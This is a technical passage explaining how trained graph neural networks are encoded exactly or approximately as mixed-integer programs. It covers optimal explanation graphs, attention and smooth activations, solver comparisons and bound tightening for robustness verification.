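The graph has three possible edges, so the program has three edge variables, a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃. The degrees are k₁ = a₁₂ + a₁₃, k₂ = a₁₂ + a₂₃ and k₃ = a₁₃ + a₂₃. Because a degree is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and each uᵢ needs only an equation. The value kᵢ − 1 can range from −1 to 1, so each vᵢ needs a binary variable zᵢ and the four ReLU constraints with L = −1 and U = 1. The solver maximises m subject to these constraints:

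| Node | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ = a₁₂ + a₁₃ | v₁ ≥ 0; v₁ ≥ a₁₂ + a₁₃ − 1; v₁ ≤ z₁; v₁ ≤ a₁₂ + a₁₃ − z₁ |
| 2 | u₂ = a₁₂ + a₂₃ | v₂ ≥ 0; v₂ ≥ a₁₂ + a₂₃ − 1; v₂ ≤ z₂; v₂ ≤ a₁₂ + a₂₃ − z₂ |
| 3 | u₃ = a₁₃ + a₂₃ | v₃ ≥ 0; v₃ ≥ a₁₃ + a₂₃ − 1; v₃ ≤ z₃; v₃ ≤ a₁₃ + a₂₃ − z₃ |

The three edge variables and the three zᵢ must be 0 or 1. The last constraint in each row comes from vᵢ ≤ (kᵢ − 1) + (1 − zᵢ), where the two ones cancel.

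In the path with node 2 in the middle, a₁₂ = a₂₃ = 1 and a₁₃ = 0. The equations give u₁ = 1, u₂ = 2 and u₃ = 1. For node 2, the constraints require v₂ ≥ 1 and v₂ ≤ z₂, so z₂ = 1 and v₂ = 1. For node 1, they require v₁ ≥ 0, v₁ ≤ z₁ and v₁ ≤ 1 − z₁. Since z₁ is either 0 or 1, one of the two upper limits is 0, so v₁ = 0. The same argument gives v₃ = 0. The margin is therefore 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

The same calculation covers all eight ways to fill in the edges:

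| Graph | Ways to number the nodes | Degrees | Sum of u | Sum of v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One edge | 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Path | 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Triangle | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

The path is the best graph, and the solver can return it with any of the three nodes in the middle.

This program contains no product constraints because the input feature is constant. A neighbour contributes a₁₂ × 1 = a₁₂. The first layer of the networks for Shapes also needs no product constraints, since every node in Shapes has the same constant feature.

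A second message-passing layer would lose this advantage. Suppose it added up the neighbours' values of u. Node 1 would receive a₁₂u₂ + a₁₃u₃, and u₂ is a variable between 0 and 2. Let e₁₂ stand for a₁₂u₂. Its four constraints are:

e₁₂ ≥ 0
e₁₂ ≤ 2a₁₂
e₁₂ ≥ u₂ − 2(1 − a₁₂)
e₁₂ ≤ u₂

On the path, a₁₂ = 1 and u₂ = 2, so e₁₂ = 2. The message in the other direction, a₁₂u₁ = 1, uses the same edge but needs a separate variable. Three nodes have six such directions, so the layer would need 12 product variables and 48 inequalities if it used both u and v.

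### Why the encoding is exact

Suppose the solver has chosen whole-number values for the edges and valid values for the input features. The product constraints then force every e in the first layer to equal the true product. The layer's equations determine each value before ReLU, and the ReLU constraints determine each value after it. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits, because its inputs are the previous layer's outputs. Every valid assignment of the variables therefore corresponds to one forward pass of the network on a graph.

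Conversely, running the network on any allowed graph and copying each intermediate value into its variable satisfies every constraint, as long as the bounds are valid. The program therefore includes every allowed graph with its true score, so the largest margin in the program is the largest margin over all these graphs.

For dense networks, *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes the formulation as exact in this sense. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions for a single unit, then applies that result to each unit in turn to cover a whole network. GNNs need only the additional step for products.

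One forward pass can correspond to several assignments, because z can be 0 or 1 when the value before ReLU is exactly zero. In the three-node program, this happens at every node with one neighbour. The empty graph and the triangle each have one valid assignment, and the other six graphs each have four, for a total of 26. McDonald and colleagues observe that these differences do not affect the output.

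The encoding is exact for the weights used in the program, which may differ slightly from the trained weights. Very small weights can cause numerical problems for solvers, so Gaines and colleagues set weights below about 10⁻⁵ to zero. They report that this barely changed the networks' behaviour, and they measured each network's accuracy after the change. Their proofs of optimality apply to these simplified networks.

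### Counting the variables

The Shapes network that Gaines and colleagues explain has two message-passing layers with 16 features per node, a dense layer with eight units and five logits. A graph with eight nodes has 28 possible edges. For such a graph, each message-passing layer has 8 × 16 = 128 ReLU units and the dense layer has eight, so the ReLUs need up to 264 binary variables in total. The first message-passing layer needs no product variables. The second needs one for each feature and each ordered pair of different nodes, or 56 × 16 = 896 variables, with 3,584 inequalities.

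Their MUTAG network is larger, with message-passing layers of 64 and 32 features per node and dense layers of 16 and eight units, followed by two logits. Each atom can be one of seven types, so the first layer also multiplies edges by variables. The table gives the counts for eight nodes, before the solver simplifies the program.

| Variables | Shapes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: possible edges | 28 | 28 |
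| Binary: atom types | 0 | 56 |
| Binary: ReLU units | 264 | 792 |
| Binary: largest rival logit | 4 | 0 |
| Binary: total | 296 | 876 |
| Continuous: products | 896 | 3,976 |

The graph therefore determines most of the binary variables. In the Shapes program, the 28 edge variables determine the other 268, except in ties, such as when a value is exactly zero before ReLU. The relaxation can still give any of these variables a fractional value, which is one reason its upper bound can be far above the best true margin.

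The second layer accounts for 3,584 of the MUTAG products, nearly all of them, because it receives 64 features from each neighbour. Applying the switch after that layer's weights would reduce this number to 1,792. In the first layer, the same change would increase the number from 392 to 3,584, because that layer turns seven features into 64. A modeller can choose the order that needs fewer products for each layer separately.

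### Big-M or bilinear constraints

The bilinear formulation instead leaves the products in the program, which modern solvers such as Gurobi accept. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the big-M formulation on QM7 and QM9, two standard collections of small molecules. For each collection, they trained five GNNs and used each one to search for the best molecule of each size from four to eight atoms. They ran each search with ten random seeds and a limit of ten hours per run, for a total of 500 runs per formulation. Both formulations included the same constraints against duplicate numberings.

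The big-M formulation proved optimality faster than the bilinear formulation in 341 of the 500 runs, and it found the optimal molecule first in 292. The remaining 159 runs include at least 26 in which neither formulation finished, because each finished only 12 of its 50 runs on QM7 molecules with eight atoms.

The table gives the QM7 results. The binary variable counts are from after Gurobi's initial simplification of the program, and the times are averages over the runs that finished.

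| Atoms | Binary variables, bilinear | Binary variables, big-M | Time, bilinear | Time, big-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 383 | 269 | 149 s | 114 s |
| 5 | 565 | 346 | 659 s | 501 s |
| 6 | 747 | 420 | 6,400 s | 4,700 s |
| 7 | 950 | 495 | 12,989 s | 10,802 s |
| 8 | 1,181 | 572 | 16,219 s | 6,606 s |

Up to seven atoms, big-M is 17% to 27% faster on average. The much larger difference at eight atoms is less reliable because each average covers only 12 runs, and the two sets of runs may differ.

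Zhang and colleagues found that Gurobi appears to convert the bilinear constraints into linear ones itself, so the experiment mostly compares a linearisation written by hand with an automatic one. For eight atoms, the big-M program had more continuous variables after simplification (2,390 against 1,608) but fewer than half as many binary ones, which the researchers suggest may explain its speed. Both formulations describe the same graphs and scores, so the choice affects only the solving time. A solver that converts products differently could change the result of the comparison.

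## Components that are not piecewise linear

The exact encoding described so far requires a piecewise linear activation function and a binary factor in every product of variables. Many popular GNNs lack one or both. The table sorts common components by what they require when the solver chooses the graph.

| Component | Difficulty | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over neighbours, including Graph Isomorphism Networks with ReLU | Edge times feature | Exact and linear |
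| Maximum over neighbours | Which neighbour is largest | Exact and linear, with many binary variables |
| Mean over neighbours | Division by the number of neighbours | Exact and linear, with extra products |
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | Division by square roots of degrees | Exact, with products of continuous variables or many extra variables |
| Tanh and sigmoid | Smooth curves | Approximation or a nonlinear solver |
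| Attention | Exponentials, division and products of continuous variables | Approximation or a nonlinear solver |

### Maximum and mean over neighbours

Some GNNs take the largest value of each feature among a node's neighbours instead of the sum. Liu and colleagues keep the switch for each edge, so that an absent edge contributes 0, and use the solver to compute the largest contribution. The result is correct only if features are never negative, which ReLU ensures in every layer after the first. If an input feature can be negative, absent edges should contribute its lower bound instead of 0. Otherwise a node whose neighbours have values −3 and −1 would receive 0 instead of −1.

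The maximum needs the same constraints as the largest rival logit, with one binary variable for each candidate. Every node needs its own maximum for every feature, so this adds many binary variables. In the eight-node Shapes program, a maximum in the second message-passing layer would add 56 × 16 = 896 binary variables to the current 296.

Averaging seems harder because it divides one variable by another, but multiplying both sides by the degree removes the division. If qᵢ is the mean over node i's neighbours, then:

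(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ) qᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

For neighbours with values 2 and 5, the equation is 2q = 7, so q = 3.5. The left side is a sum of terms aᵢⱼqᵢ, each a binary variable times a bounded continuous one, so Gaines and colleagues linearise these terms the same way as the products on the right. Read literally, their printed matrix equation sums the left side over all nodes, which gives every node the same total. The equation above instead matches their description.

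Averaging in this way doubles the number of products, from 896 to 1,792 in the second Shapes layer. Moving everything to one side avoids the increase:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(qᵢ − xⱼ) = 0

Each pair of nodes now needs only one product per feature, but the factor qᵢ − xⱼ has a wider range than xⱼ, which may loosen the relaxation.

A node without neighbours needs separate treatment. Its equation is 0 × q = 0, which any q satisfies, so the solver could invent whatever message raises the score most. Liu and colleagues, who write the product of degree and mean directly into their constraints, prevent this with a further condition:

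−M × degree ≤ q ≤ M × degree

This condition forces q to be 0 when the degree is zero. If M is large enough, it has no effect at higher degrees. An explanation search restricted to connected graphs with at least two nodes can omit it because every node then has a neighbour.

### Square roots of degrees

A GCN layer adds up the features of a node and its neighbours, but scales each contribution by the degrees at both ends of the edge:

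x′ᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ xₗW / √(dᵢdₗ))

The sum includes node i itself, and dᵢ is its number of neighbours plus one. On the path 1–2–3, the values of d are 2, 3 and 2, so the weight between nodes 1 and 2 is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 makes all three values 3 and lowers that weight to 1/3, even though the edge between nodes 1 and 2 has not changed.

On a known graph, all these weights are constants and the layer is linear apart from ReLU. For an unknown graph, McDonald and colleagues replace the formula with a lookup table. Degrees are whole numbers, and in their molecules no atom has more than four neighbours, so the pair (dᵢ, dₗ) can take at most 25 values. For each pair of nodes, the program has one binary variable per table entry, and constraints set only the variable that matches the actual degrees to 1. The weight is then the sum of the table entries, each multiplied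 by its binary variable, which is linear. A big-M constraint sets the weight to zero if the edge is absent.

The remaining obstacle is that the layer multiplies the weight, now a continuous variable, by the features, which are also continuous. McDonald and colleagues leave these products in the program, so their GCN formulation is bilinear. Gaines and colleagues describe this formulation as linear, which is true only when the graph is known.

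The bilinear program has an advantage in deep networks. The weights depend only on the graph, so all layers share them, whereas GraphSAGE needs new switching constraints in every layer. McDonald and colleagues tried seven network sizes with molecules of four, six and eight atoms and a ten-hour time limit. They solved six of the 21 GCN problems and five of the 21 GraphSAGE problems. For four atoms and one hidden layer of 32 features, the GCN took 6,426 seconds and GraphSAGE took 1,045. With 64 features, the GCN took 13,404 seconds and GraphSAGE took 30,248. The two architectures had different trained weights, so these times are weak evidence about the encodings alone, but they show that small cases can be solved despite the bilinear terms.

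A fully linear GCN encoding is also possible, because 1/√(dᵢdₗ) is the product of 1/√dᵢ and 1/√dₗ. The program can divide each node's features by the square root of its own d, add up the results over the node and its neighbours, and divide the total by the square root of the receiving node's d. Let zₚ be a binary variable that equals 1 if d = p. Then:

x/√d = Σₚ (1/√p) zₚx

Every product zₚx has a binary factor, so the usual four inequalities encode it exactly. For eight atoms with 16 features and one to four neighbours each, each of the two divisions needs 512 products and the sum over neighbours needs 896. The total is 1,920, about twice as many as a GraphSAGE layer needs, so a linear program is not necessarily faster to solve.

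### Weights that depend on the graph

The general big-M and bilinear formulations that Zhang and colleagues compared in experiments do not cover mean aggregation or GCNs unless the modeller adds constraints like those above. Zhang and colleagues list GCNs among the architectures that fit their general layer formula, but the formulations also assume that the weights and biases are constants. A mean gives each of k neighbours the weight 1/k, so the weight changes with the graph. They call this restriction a limitation of their framework and note that formulations for some other architectures are possible.

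Attention violates the assumption more seriously, because its weights depend on the features as well as the graph. In the standard form, which *Combining Graph Attention Networks and Distributed Optimization for Multi-Robot Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2025) sets out, a layer first multiplies every node's features by a learned matrix. A small learned function then assigns a score eₙₘ to each neighbour m of node n, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

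αₙₘ = exp(eₙₘ) / Σₚ exp(eₙₚ)

The denominator sums over all of node n's neighbours. The node's new features are the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed features, usually passed through an activation function.

Suppose a node has two neighbours with features 2 and 5 and scores 0 and 1. Their weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the weighted sum is 4.19. Adding an edge to a third neighbour with feature 0 and score 1 changes the weights to 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, which reduces the contributions of both existing neighbours and lowers the sum to 2.42.

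The attention scores are often piecewise linear, since a common choice is a linear function followed by a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Normalizing the scores with a softmax introduces an exponential, which is a smooth curve, and a division. Multiplying out the division gives αₙₘ × Σₚ exp(eₙₚ) = exp(eₙₘ), which contains a product of two continuous variables, and weighting the features requires another such product. No finite set of linear constraints and binary variables represents these relations exactly over a continuous range.

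If the network has not been trained yet, its designer can avoid the exponential by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. The products of weights and features are still quadratic terms.

### Why the final softmax does no harm

A program for the margin can leave out the network's final softmax. The exponential is increasing and all classes share the same denominator, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Liu and colleagues use this in verification, where they only need to check whether another class's logit can reach that of the predicted class.

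Softmax inside an attention layer is different because later layers use the actual weights. In the example with two neighbours, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 have the same order as 0.73 and 0.27 but give a quite different sum.

### Approximating a curve with straight pieces

For a smooth activation function, the modeller can choose points t₁, t₂ and so on along the horizontal axis and join the corresponding points on the curve with straight lines. For tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, the constraints are:

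x = Σₖ λₖtₖ
y = Σₖ λₖ tanh(tₖ)
the λₖ are zero or larger and add up to 1

Here x is the input to the function and y its approximate output. Binary variables, one per segment in the simplest version, ensure that only the two λₖ at the ends of the chosen segment can be positive. At x = 0.75, with points at 0.5 and 1, both λ values are ½ and y is 0.612, compared with a true value of 0.635.

A standard formula limits the error on a segment of width h:

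error ≤ h² × max |f″| / 8

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. If f″ has the constant value c, the curve is a parabola, and the straight line is furthest from it at the middle of the segment, where the distance is |c|h²/8 for a segment of width h. For any smooth curve, replacing |c| with the largest value of |f″| on the segment gives an upper bound on the distance.

For tanh, f″ = −2 tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)). Its absolute value reaches a maximum of 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77 where tanh²(x) = ⅓. Segments of width 0.5 therefore have an error of at most 0.25 × 0.77 / 8 ≈ 0.024. The error at x = 0.75 is 0.023, close to this bound. The sigmoid is half as tall as tanh and twice as wide, so its largest second derivative is one eighth as large and the bound falls to 0.003.

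Twelve segments of width 0.5 cover the range from −3 to 3. Beyond that range, tanh is within 0.005 of −1 or 1, so one flat piece on each side is enough. A tanh unit then needs up to 14 binary variables, compared with one for a ReLU unit. If the 264 units in the eight-node Shapes network used tanh, they would need up to 3,696. Halving the segment width cuts the error bound to a quarter but roughly doubles the number of binary variables.

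*Model reduction, machine learning based global optimisation for large-scale steady state nonlinear systems* (2024) uses this kind of approximation to speed up global optimisation with neural networks, and also proposes training ReLU networks instead. Training a ReLU network suits engineers who need a model of a physical system, but it is less useful for explanation, because the best graph for the new network may not be the best for the tanh network the user wants to understand.

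Attention takes more work because it involves exponentials and products of continuous variables. If straight pieces of width 0.5 replace the exponential, each approximate value is between 0% and 3.2% too high, so each attention weight is within about 3.2% of its true value. The products need a separate approximation. One method uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 to replace each product with two squares, which straight pieces can also approximate because each square is a function of one variable.

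### What remains of the guarantee

After such an approximation, the solver's proof applies to the approximate network. It still supports a weaker claim about the real one. Let m(G) be the true margin and m̃(G) the approximate margin, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every allowed graph. The solver returns a graph G₀ and an upper bound B on the approximate margin. The gap between them is γ = B − m̃(G₀). If G* is the graph with the largest true margin, then:

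m(G₀) ≥ m̃(G₀) − ε = B − γ − ε ≥ m̃(G*) − γ − ε ≥ m(G*) − γ − 2ε

The returned graph is therefore within 2ε + γ of the true optimum. The ε is doubled because the approximation may overestimate the value of G₀ and underestimate that of G*, each by up to ε.

The user can remove the first of these by running G₀ through the real network. Suppose the solver returns an approximate margin of 12.0 and an upper bound of 12.5, with ε = 0.3. The formula allows a shortfall of up to 1.1. No graph can have a true margin above 12.5 + 0.3 = 12.8, so if the real network gives G₀ a margin of 12.1, the shortfall is at most 12.8 − 12.1 = 0.7.

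Proofs that no graph meets a given condition need a similar allowance for approximation error. For example, in a search for graphs near the boundary between two classes, each approximate logit may be wrong by up to ε, so the difference between the two logits may be wrong by up to 2ε. To prove that no graph has true logits within δ of each other, the solver has to rule out every graph whose approximate logits are within δ + 2ε of each other.

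### How errors grow through the layers

The interpolation formula bounds the error of a single unit, whereas ε is the error in the margin. Later layers multiply the errors of earlier ones by their weights and add the results. Let η be the largest error from replacing tanh with straight pieces, and let r be the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights entering any unit. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh does not enlarge an error in its input. If each output of one layer is wrong by at most E, each output of the next is wrong by at most rE + η.

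In a message-passing layer, r includes the weights for every neighbour. Suppose that the weights on a node's own features add up to 1 in absolute value, those on each neighbour's features add up to 0.5, and no node has more than four neighbours. Then r = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. With η = 0.024, the limits for three successive layers are:

- first layer: 0.024
- second layer: 3 × 0.024 + 0.024 = 0.096
- third layer: 3 × 0.096 + 0.024 = 0.312

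Sum pooling over eight nodes raises the last figure to about 2.5. If the margin combines the pooled features with weights that total 2 in absolute value, ε is about 5, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of 10 plus the solver's gap. The guarantee would then be nearly useless for the non-mutagen class in MUTAG, where the best margins found were between 16 and 19. With mean pooling, ε would be about 0.6. Making the segments a quarter as wide would divide either value of ε by 16.

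These are worst cases, in which every unit errs by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction. Actual errors partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this. A user can compare the two networks on thousands of graphs and find much smaller differences, but the sample may miss the graph with the largest margin.

The constraints can also account for the approximation error by letting y lie anywhere within η of the straight pieces, instead of requiring it to lie on them. Every forward pass of the real network then satisfies the constraints, so the solver's upper bound applies to the real network without a separate calculation of ε. The bound may still be loose, because the constraints allow the most favourable error in every unit.

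### Solving the nonlinear program globally

A global nonlinear solver keeps the smooth functions in the program and encloses each in a convex region. Between 0 and 2, for example, tanh is concave, so it lies above the straight line that joins its endpoints and below each of its tangents. At x = 1, the line is at 0.48 and the curve at 0.76. If this relaxation is too loose, the solver splits the range at 1 and draws a new line for each half. At the midpoints of the two halves, the new lines are 0.08 and 0.04 below the curve.

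This method is called spatial branch and bound because it splits the ranges of continuous variables as well as binary ones. It treats a product of two continuous variables in the same way. The McCormick envelope, which is exact when one factor is binary, leaves a gap here of up to a quarter of the product of the two ranges. For an attention weight between 0 and 1 and a feature between 0 and 10, the gap can be as large as 2.5, and halving both ranges reduces this maximum to 0.625.

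The resulting upper bound holds for the real network, up to the solver's numerical tolerances. A solver splits a long formula into several short constraints, and a solution may satisfy each constraint within tolerance but violate the original formula by more than the tolerance. Running the returned graph through the network reveals any such discrepancy in its score.

*Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2018) distinguishes two ways to apply global nonlinear methods to trained networks. A full-space formulation gives the solver every intermediate value in the network as a variable, which makes the problem very large. A reduced-space formulation does not pass all of the intermediate variables and their constraints to the solver, which can branch on the network's inputs while the relaxations pass from layer to layer.

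The reduced-space approach suits explanation graphs whose inputs are edges and atom types, because these inputs are all binary. Once the search has fixed them, a forward pass determines everything else, including the attention weights. The search can therefore split on the inputs alone and must end after a finite number of steps, however many smooth functions the network contains. Its running time depends on how early the upper bounds rule out partly chosen graphs.

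General-purpose solvers have only recently made such models convenient to write. Before version 11, Gurobi approximated functions such as the exponential with straight line segments, so an optimality proof for a tanh network would have applied only to the approximation. Version 11, released in November 2023, could treat such functions exactly if the user changed a setting. According to Gurobi's list of releases, version 12 followed a year later with global solving of more general nonlinear formulas. The *Nonlinear Constraints* page of Gurobi's manual still describes a fixed piecewise linear approximation as an option for functions of one variable, so anyone relying on an optimality proof should check whether the solver approximated the functions.

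Solvers are also getting faster. Gurobi's *What's New* reports that version 14.0, announced in November (Gurobi, 2026), solves mixed-integer nonlinear problems more than twice as fast as version 13.0 on average across the company's own collection of models. SCIP (2025), an open-source solver, also uses spatial branch and bound, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that it is faster than version 9.0 on both linear and nonlinear mixed-integer problems. None of these benchmarks is specific to neural networks.

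### Certificates for attention networks

The closest test of global solving with attention is a Delft thesis, *Mixed-Integer Non-linear Formulation for Optimisation over Trained Transformer Models*. It encodes a trained transformer, in which every element of a sequence can attend to every other, for a global solver and tests it on a trajectory problem, a verification problem and the optimisation of a chemical reactor. Problems with small transformers took under three minutes to solve, but larger transformers quickly became intractable. A graph attention network would involve the same exponentials and products, with the edges as additional unknowns.

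Better bounds on attention could help. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that a softmax-weighted sum of fixed values, with each score known only to lie in an interval, is smallest when every score is at one end of its interval. With K scores there are 2ᴷ such combinations, but only K + 1 need checking, because the minimum gives the smallest values, up to some cutoff, their highest scores and the rest their lowest. For two neighbours with features 2 and 5 and each score between 0 and 1, the sum must lie between 2.81 and 4.19. The same calculation works for an undecided edge if the smallest possible exponential of its score is set to zero, provided that at least one neighbour is certain.

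In their tests on small image classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, this bound raised the share of images proven robust from 20.3% to 77.8% at one level of disturbance. They also prove that no better bound is possible from the score intervals alone. But in a network, the scores and values depend on the same features and can't vary independently, so the true range may be much narrower. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that exact methods, including integer programming, work on small instances but do not scale to dense softmax attention.

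Cruder bounds can be too loose to be useful. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026) derives a limit on how much the output of a graph attention network can change when edges change. Even for a single edge, this limit is never lower than a simple cap on the distance between any two of the network's outputs, because the derivation uses the largest possible shift in attention wherever a neighbourhood changes, even if the new neighbour receives almost no weight. A branch-and-bound search with bounds of this kind would discard hardly any graphs.

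No published work appears to have proved an explanation graph optimal for an attention-based GNN. Gaines and colleagues give no encoding for attention, and the exact verifier of Liu and colleagues covers only sums, maxima and means. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) offers a certificate that applies to any GNN classifier, but it certifies that the explanation for one input is stable, not that it is optimal. The method divides the input graph into parts and combines the resulting explanations by voting. The paper proves that a given number of the most important edges will stay in the explanation if an attacker changes no more than a certain number of edges.

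## Tightening bounds and removing duplicate numberings

An exact program can still take far too long to solve. Narrowing the ranges that the big-M constraints use and excluding most duplicate numberings of each graph both shorten the search. Neither changes the best margin, so the proof of optimality remains valid.

### How a loose range weakens the relaxation

Take a ReLU unit whose value before activation, p, lies between L and U. The relaxation lets the unit's binary variable z take any value from 0 to 1, and the largest output it then allows is:

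U(p − L) / (U − L)

At p = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5 when the range is −1 to 1 and up to 5 when it is −10 to 10.

The three-node network encoded earlier shows the effect on a whole program. Its margin was m = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − 1.5(v₁ + v₂ + v₃), where vᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ − 1) and kᵢ is the degree of node i. If the network has two classes, the margin for the other class is −m. The empty graph has the largest margin for that class, 0, because −m is negative for every other graph.

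The true range of kᵢ − 1 is −1 to 1. With this range, the optimum of the relaxation is also 0, and the solver can stop at once. With a range of −10 to 10, the relaxation can leave out every edge, set each zᵢ to 0.45 and raise each vᵢ to 4.5, which gives an optimum of 3 × 1.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. The solver then has to branch many times to bring this bound down to 0. A range of −2 to 2 still gives an optimum of 2.25.

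For the original class, loosening the range does not change the upper bound. It stays at 3, while the true optimum is 2.5. Raising vᵢ lowers m, so vᵢ in the relaxation's optimum is as low as vᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ kᵢ − 1 allow, and neither inequality depends on the range. In a larger network, a unit usually raises some later values and lowers others, so its range matters for every class.

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to compute ranges for dense networks that classify handwritten digits. In each of its 85 verification problems, a minimum of zero or more proves that the network is safe. The relaxation's minimum averaged −25,232 with the simplest ranges and −0.64 with much tighter ranges from a slower method. With the tight ranges, 654 of about 756 ReLU units were provably always on or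 always off, and so needed no binary variable, compared with 122 with the simple ranges. Within 20 minutes per problem, the solver settled 37 problems with the simple ranges and 79 with the tight ones.

### Passing ranges from layer to layer

The simplest ranges come from interval propagation, which starts with the limits on the input and works forward through the network. It needs three rules:

- For a weighted sum, the lower bound multiplies each positive weight by its input's lower bound and each negative weight by its input's upper bound, then adds the constant b. The upper bound does the reverse.
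- For an edge times a feature between L and U, the range is min(0, L) to max(0, U), because the edge may be absent.
- For ReLU, the range is max(0, L) to max(0, U).

Gaines and colleagues compute their ranges this way, starting from the limits on X and A, and find it faster than automated tightening procedures. Their printed formula for a weighted sum has a plus sign where negative weights require a minus. For a weight of −1 and an input between 1 and 2, it would give a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 1, but the correct range is −2 to −1.

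The toy layer from the start shows how the ranges loosen. Its nodes have features 1, 2 and 4, and each node subtracts half the sum of its neighbours' values from its own. The table gives the values before ReLU for two applications of the layer, with all three edges unknown.

| Node | Range in layer 1 | Interval range in layer 2 | True range in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 1 | −3 to 1 | −2.5 to 1 |
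| 2 | −0.5 to 2 | −2.5 to 2 | −1.5 to 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 to 4 |

For node 3, interval propagation subtracts half of 1 and half of 2 from 2.5, which gives a lower bound of 1. No graph produces these three values together. Node 3 falls to 2.5 only when it is joined to both other nodes, and then both of those nodes output 0. Interval propagation does not account for this because it treats the values as independent.

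The errors compound with depth. Liu and colleagues measured the average distance between the lower and upper bounds in three-layer networks. For networks that sum over neighbours, the distance on the citation network Cora was 0.67 in the first layer, 9.29 in the second and 104.66 in the third.

Weight regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, can also help. Gaines and colleagues found that it shortened their solution times, probably in part because it narrowed the ranges.

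### Ranges that use a reference graph

In robustness verification, an attacker starts from a known graph and may change only a limited number of edges, called the budget. Hojny and colleagues use the budget to narrow the ranges. Interval propagation lets any node act as a neighbour if this lowers the sum. Their static tightening starts from the node's original neighbours and makes only the worst changes that the budget allows:

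lower bound = b + (sum of cᵤ over the original neighbours) + (sum of the q most negative changes)

Here cᵤ is the smallest contribution node u can make, and q is the number of edges the attacker may change at this node. Removing neighbour u changes the sum by −cᵤ, and adding u changes it by cᵤ. If fewer than q changes are negative, the formula uses only those. The calculation runs once, before the solver starts, and takes a few milliseconds.

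Their worked example has six nodes, numbered 0 to 5. Node 0 receives messages from itself, node 1 and node 2, and the attacker may make up to three changes. Interval propagation gives node 0's next value a range of −9 to 9. With three changes, the attacker can lower that value most by removing node 2 and adding nodes 3 and 4, so the lower bound can be raised to −4. The upper bound stays at 9.

Aggressive tightening repeats the calculation during branch and bound, using the edges that the solver has already decided. Suppose that in one part of the search, the solver has removed node 1, added node 4, kept node 2 and left node 3 out. The first two decisions use up two of the three allowed changes, and the other two use none because they match the original graph. With one change left, the range shrinks to −1 to 4. This range holds only in this part of the search, so SCIP adds the tighter inequalities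 only there. Gurobi does not support such local constraints.

Hojny and colleagues built both methods into a verifier, SCIP-MPNN, and tested it on networks with three message-passing layers. The graphs came from MUTAG and from ENZYMES, a collection of 600 protein graphs in six classes. Each instance paired one graph with a total budget of 1% to 10% of its edges, and the time limit was two hours. They left out instances on which the solvers disagreed.

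| Solver and ranges | ENZYMES: solved of 5,915 | ENZYMES: average time | MUTAG: solved of 1,589 | MUTAG: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP, interval | 5,579 | 606 s | 1,575 | 680 s |
| SCIP, static | 5,831 | 231 s | 1,589 | 196 s |
| SCIP, aggressive | 5,817 | 246 s | 1,589 | 208 s |
| Gurobi, interval | 5,892 | 86 s | 1,589 | 35 s |
| Gurobi, static | 5,895 | 75 s | 1,589 | 60 s |

Static tightening let SCIP solve 266 more instances, 252 on ENZYMES and 14 on MUTAG. On robust instances, where no attack succeeds, SCIP took about 3 times as long as Gurobi with static tightening, down from about 10 times without it.

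Yet on MUTAG it made Gurobi slower. Most MUTAG instances are not robust, and one successful attack is enough to prove that, so good bounds help little. On the 44 robust MUTAG instances, static tightening cut Gurobi's average time from 162 to 74 seconds. SCIP was also fastest on these instances with aggressive tightening, taking 29% less time on average than with static tightening. Searching for an explanation is more like solving these robust instances, because the search ends only when the solver has proved that no better graph exists.

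### Tight ranges for the maximum and the mean

The formula above is for sums. Liu and colleagues derive ranges for the maximum and the mean over neighbours in GNNev, their own verifier. In their example, a node has five possible neighbours and the attacker may change one edge:

| Neighbour | Edge | Range of its value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Present, cannot change | 0 to 1 |
| B | Present, removable | 2 to 3 |
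| C | Present, removable | 3 to 5 |
| D | Absent, can be added | −3 to 4 |
| E | Absent, can be added | −2 to 2 |

The maximum is lowest if the attacker removes C. B then contributes at least 2, so the lower bound is 2. A method that ignores the budget uses the lowest value in the table, −3, as the lower bound. Both methods give an upper bound of 5.

For the mean, the attacker does best by adding D, which gives a lower bound of (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5 and an upper bound of (1 + 3 + 5 + 4)/4 = 3.25. The plain method can remove both B and C and add both D and E, so its lower bound is (0 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1.67. Its upper bound is 3.33.

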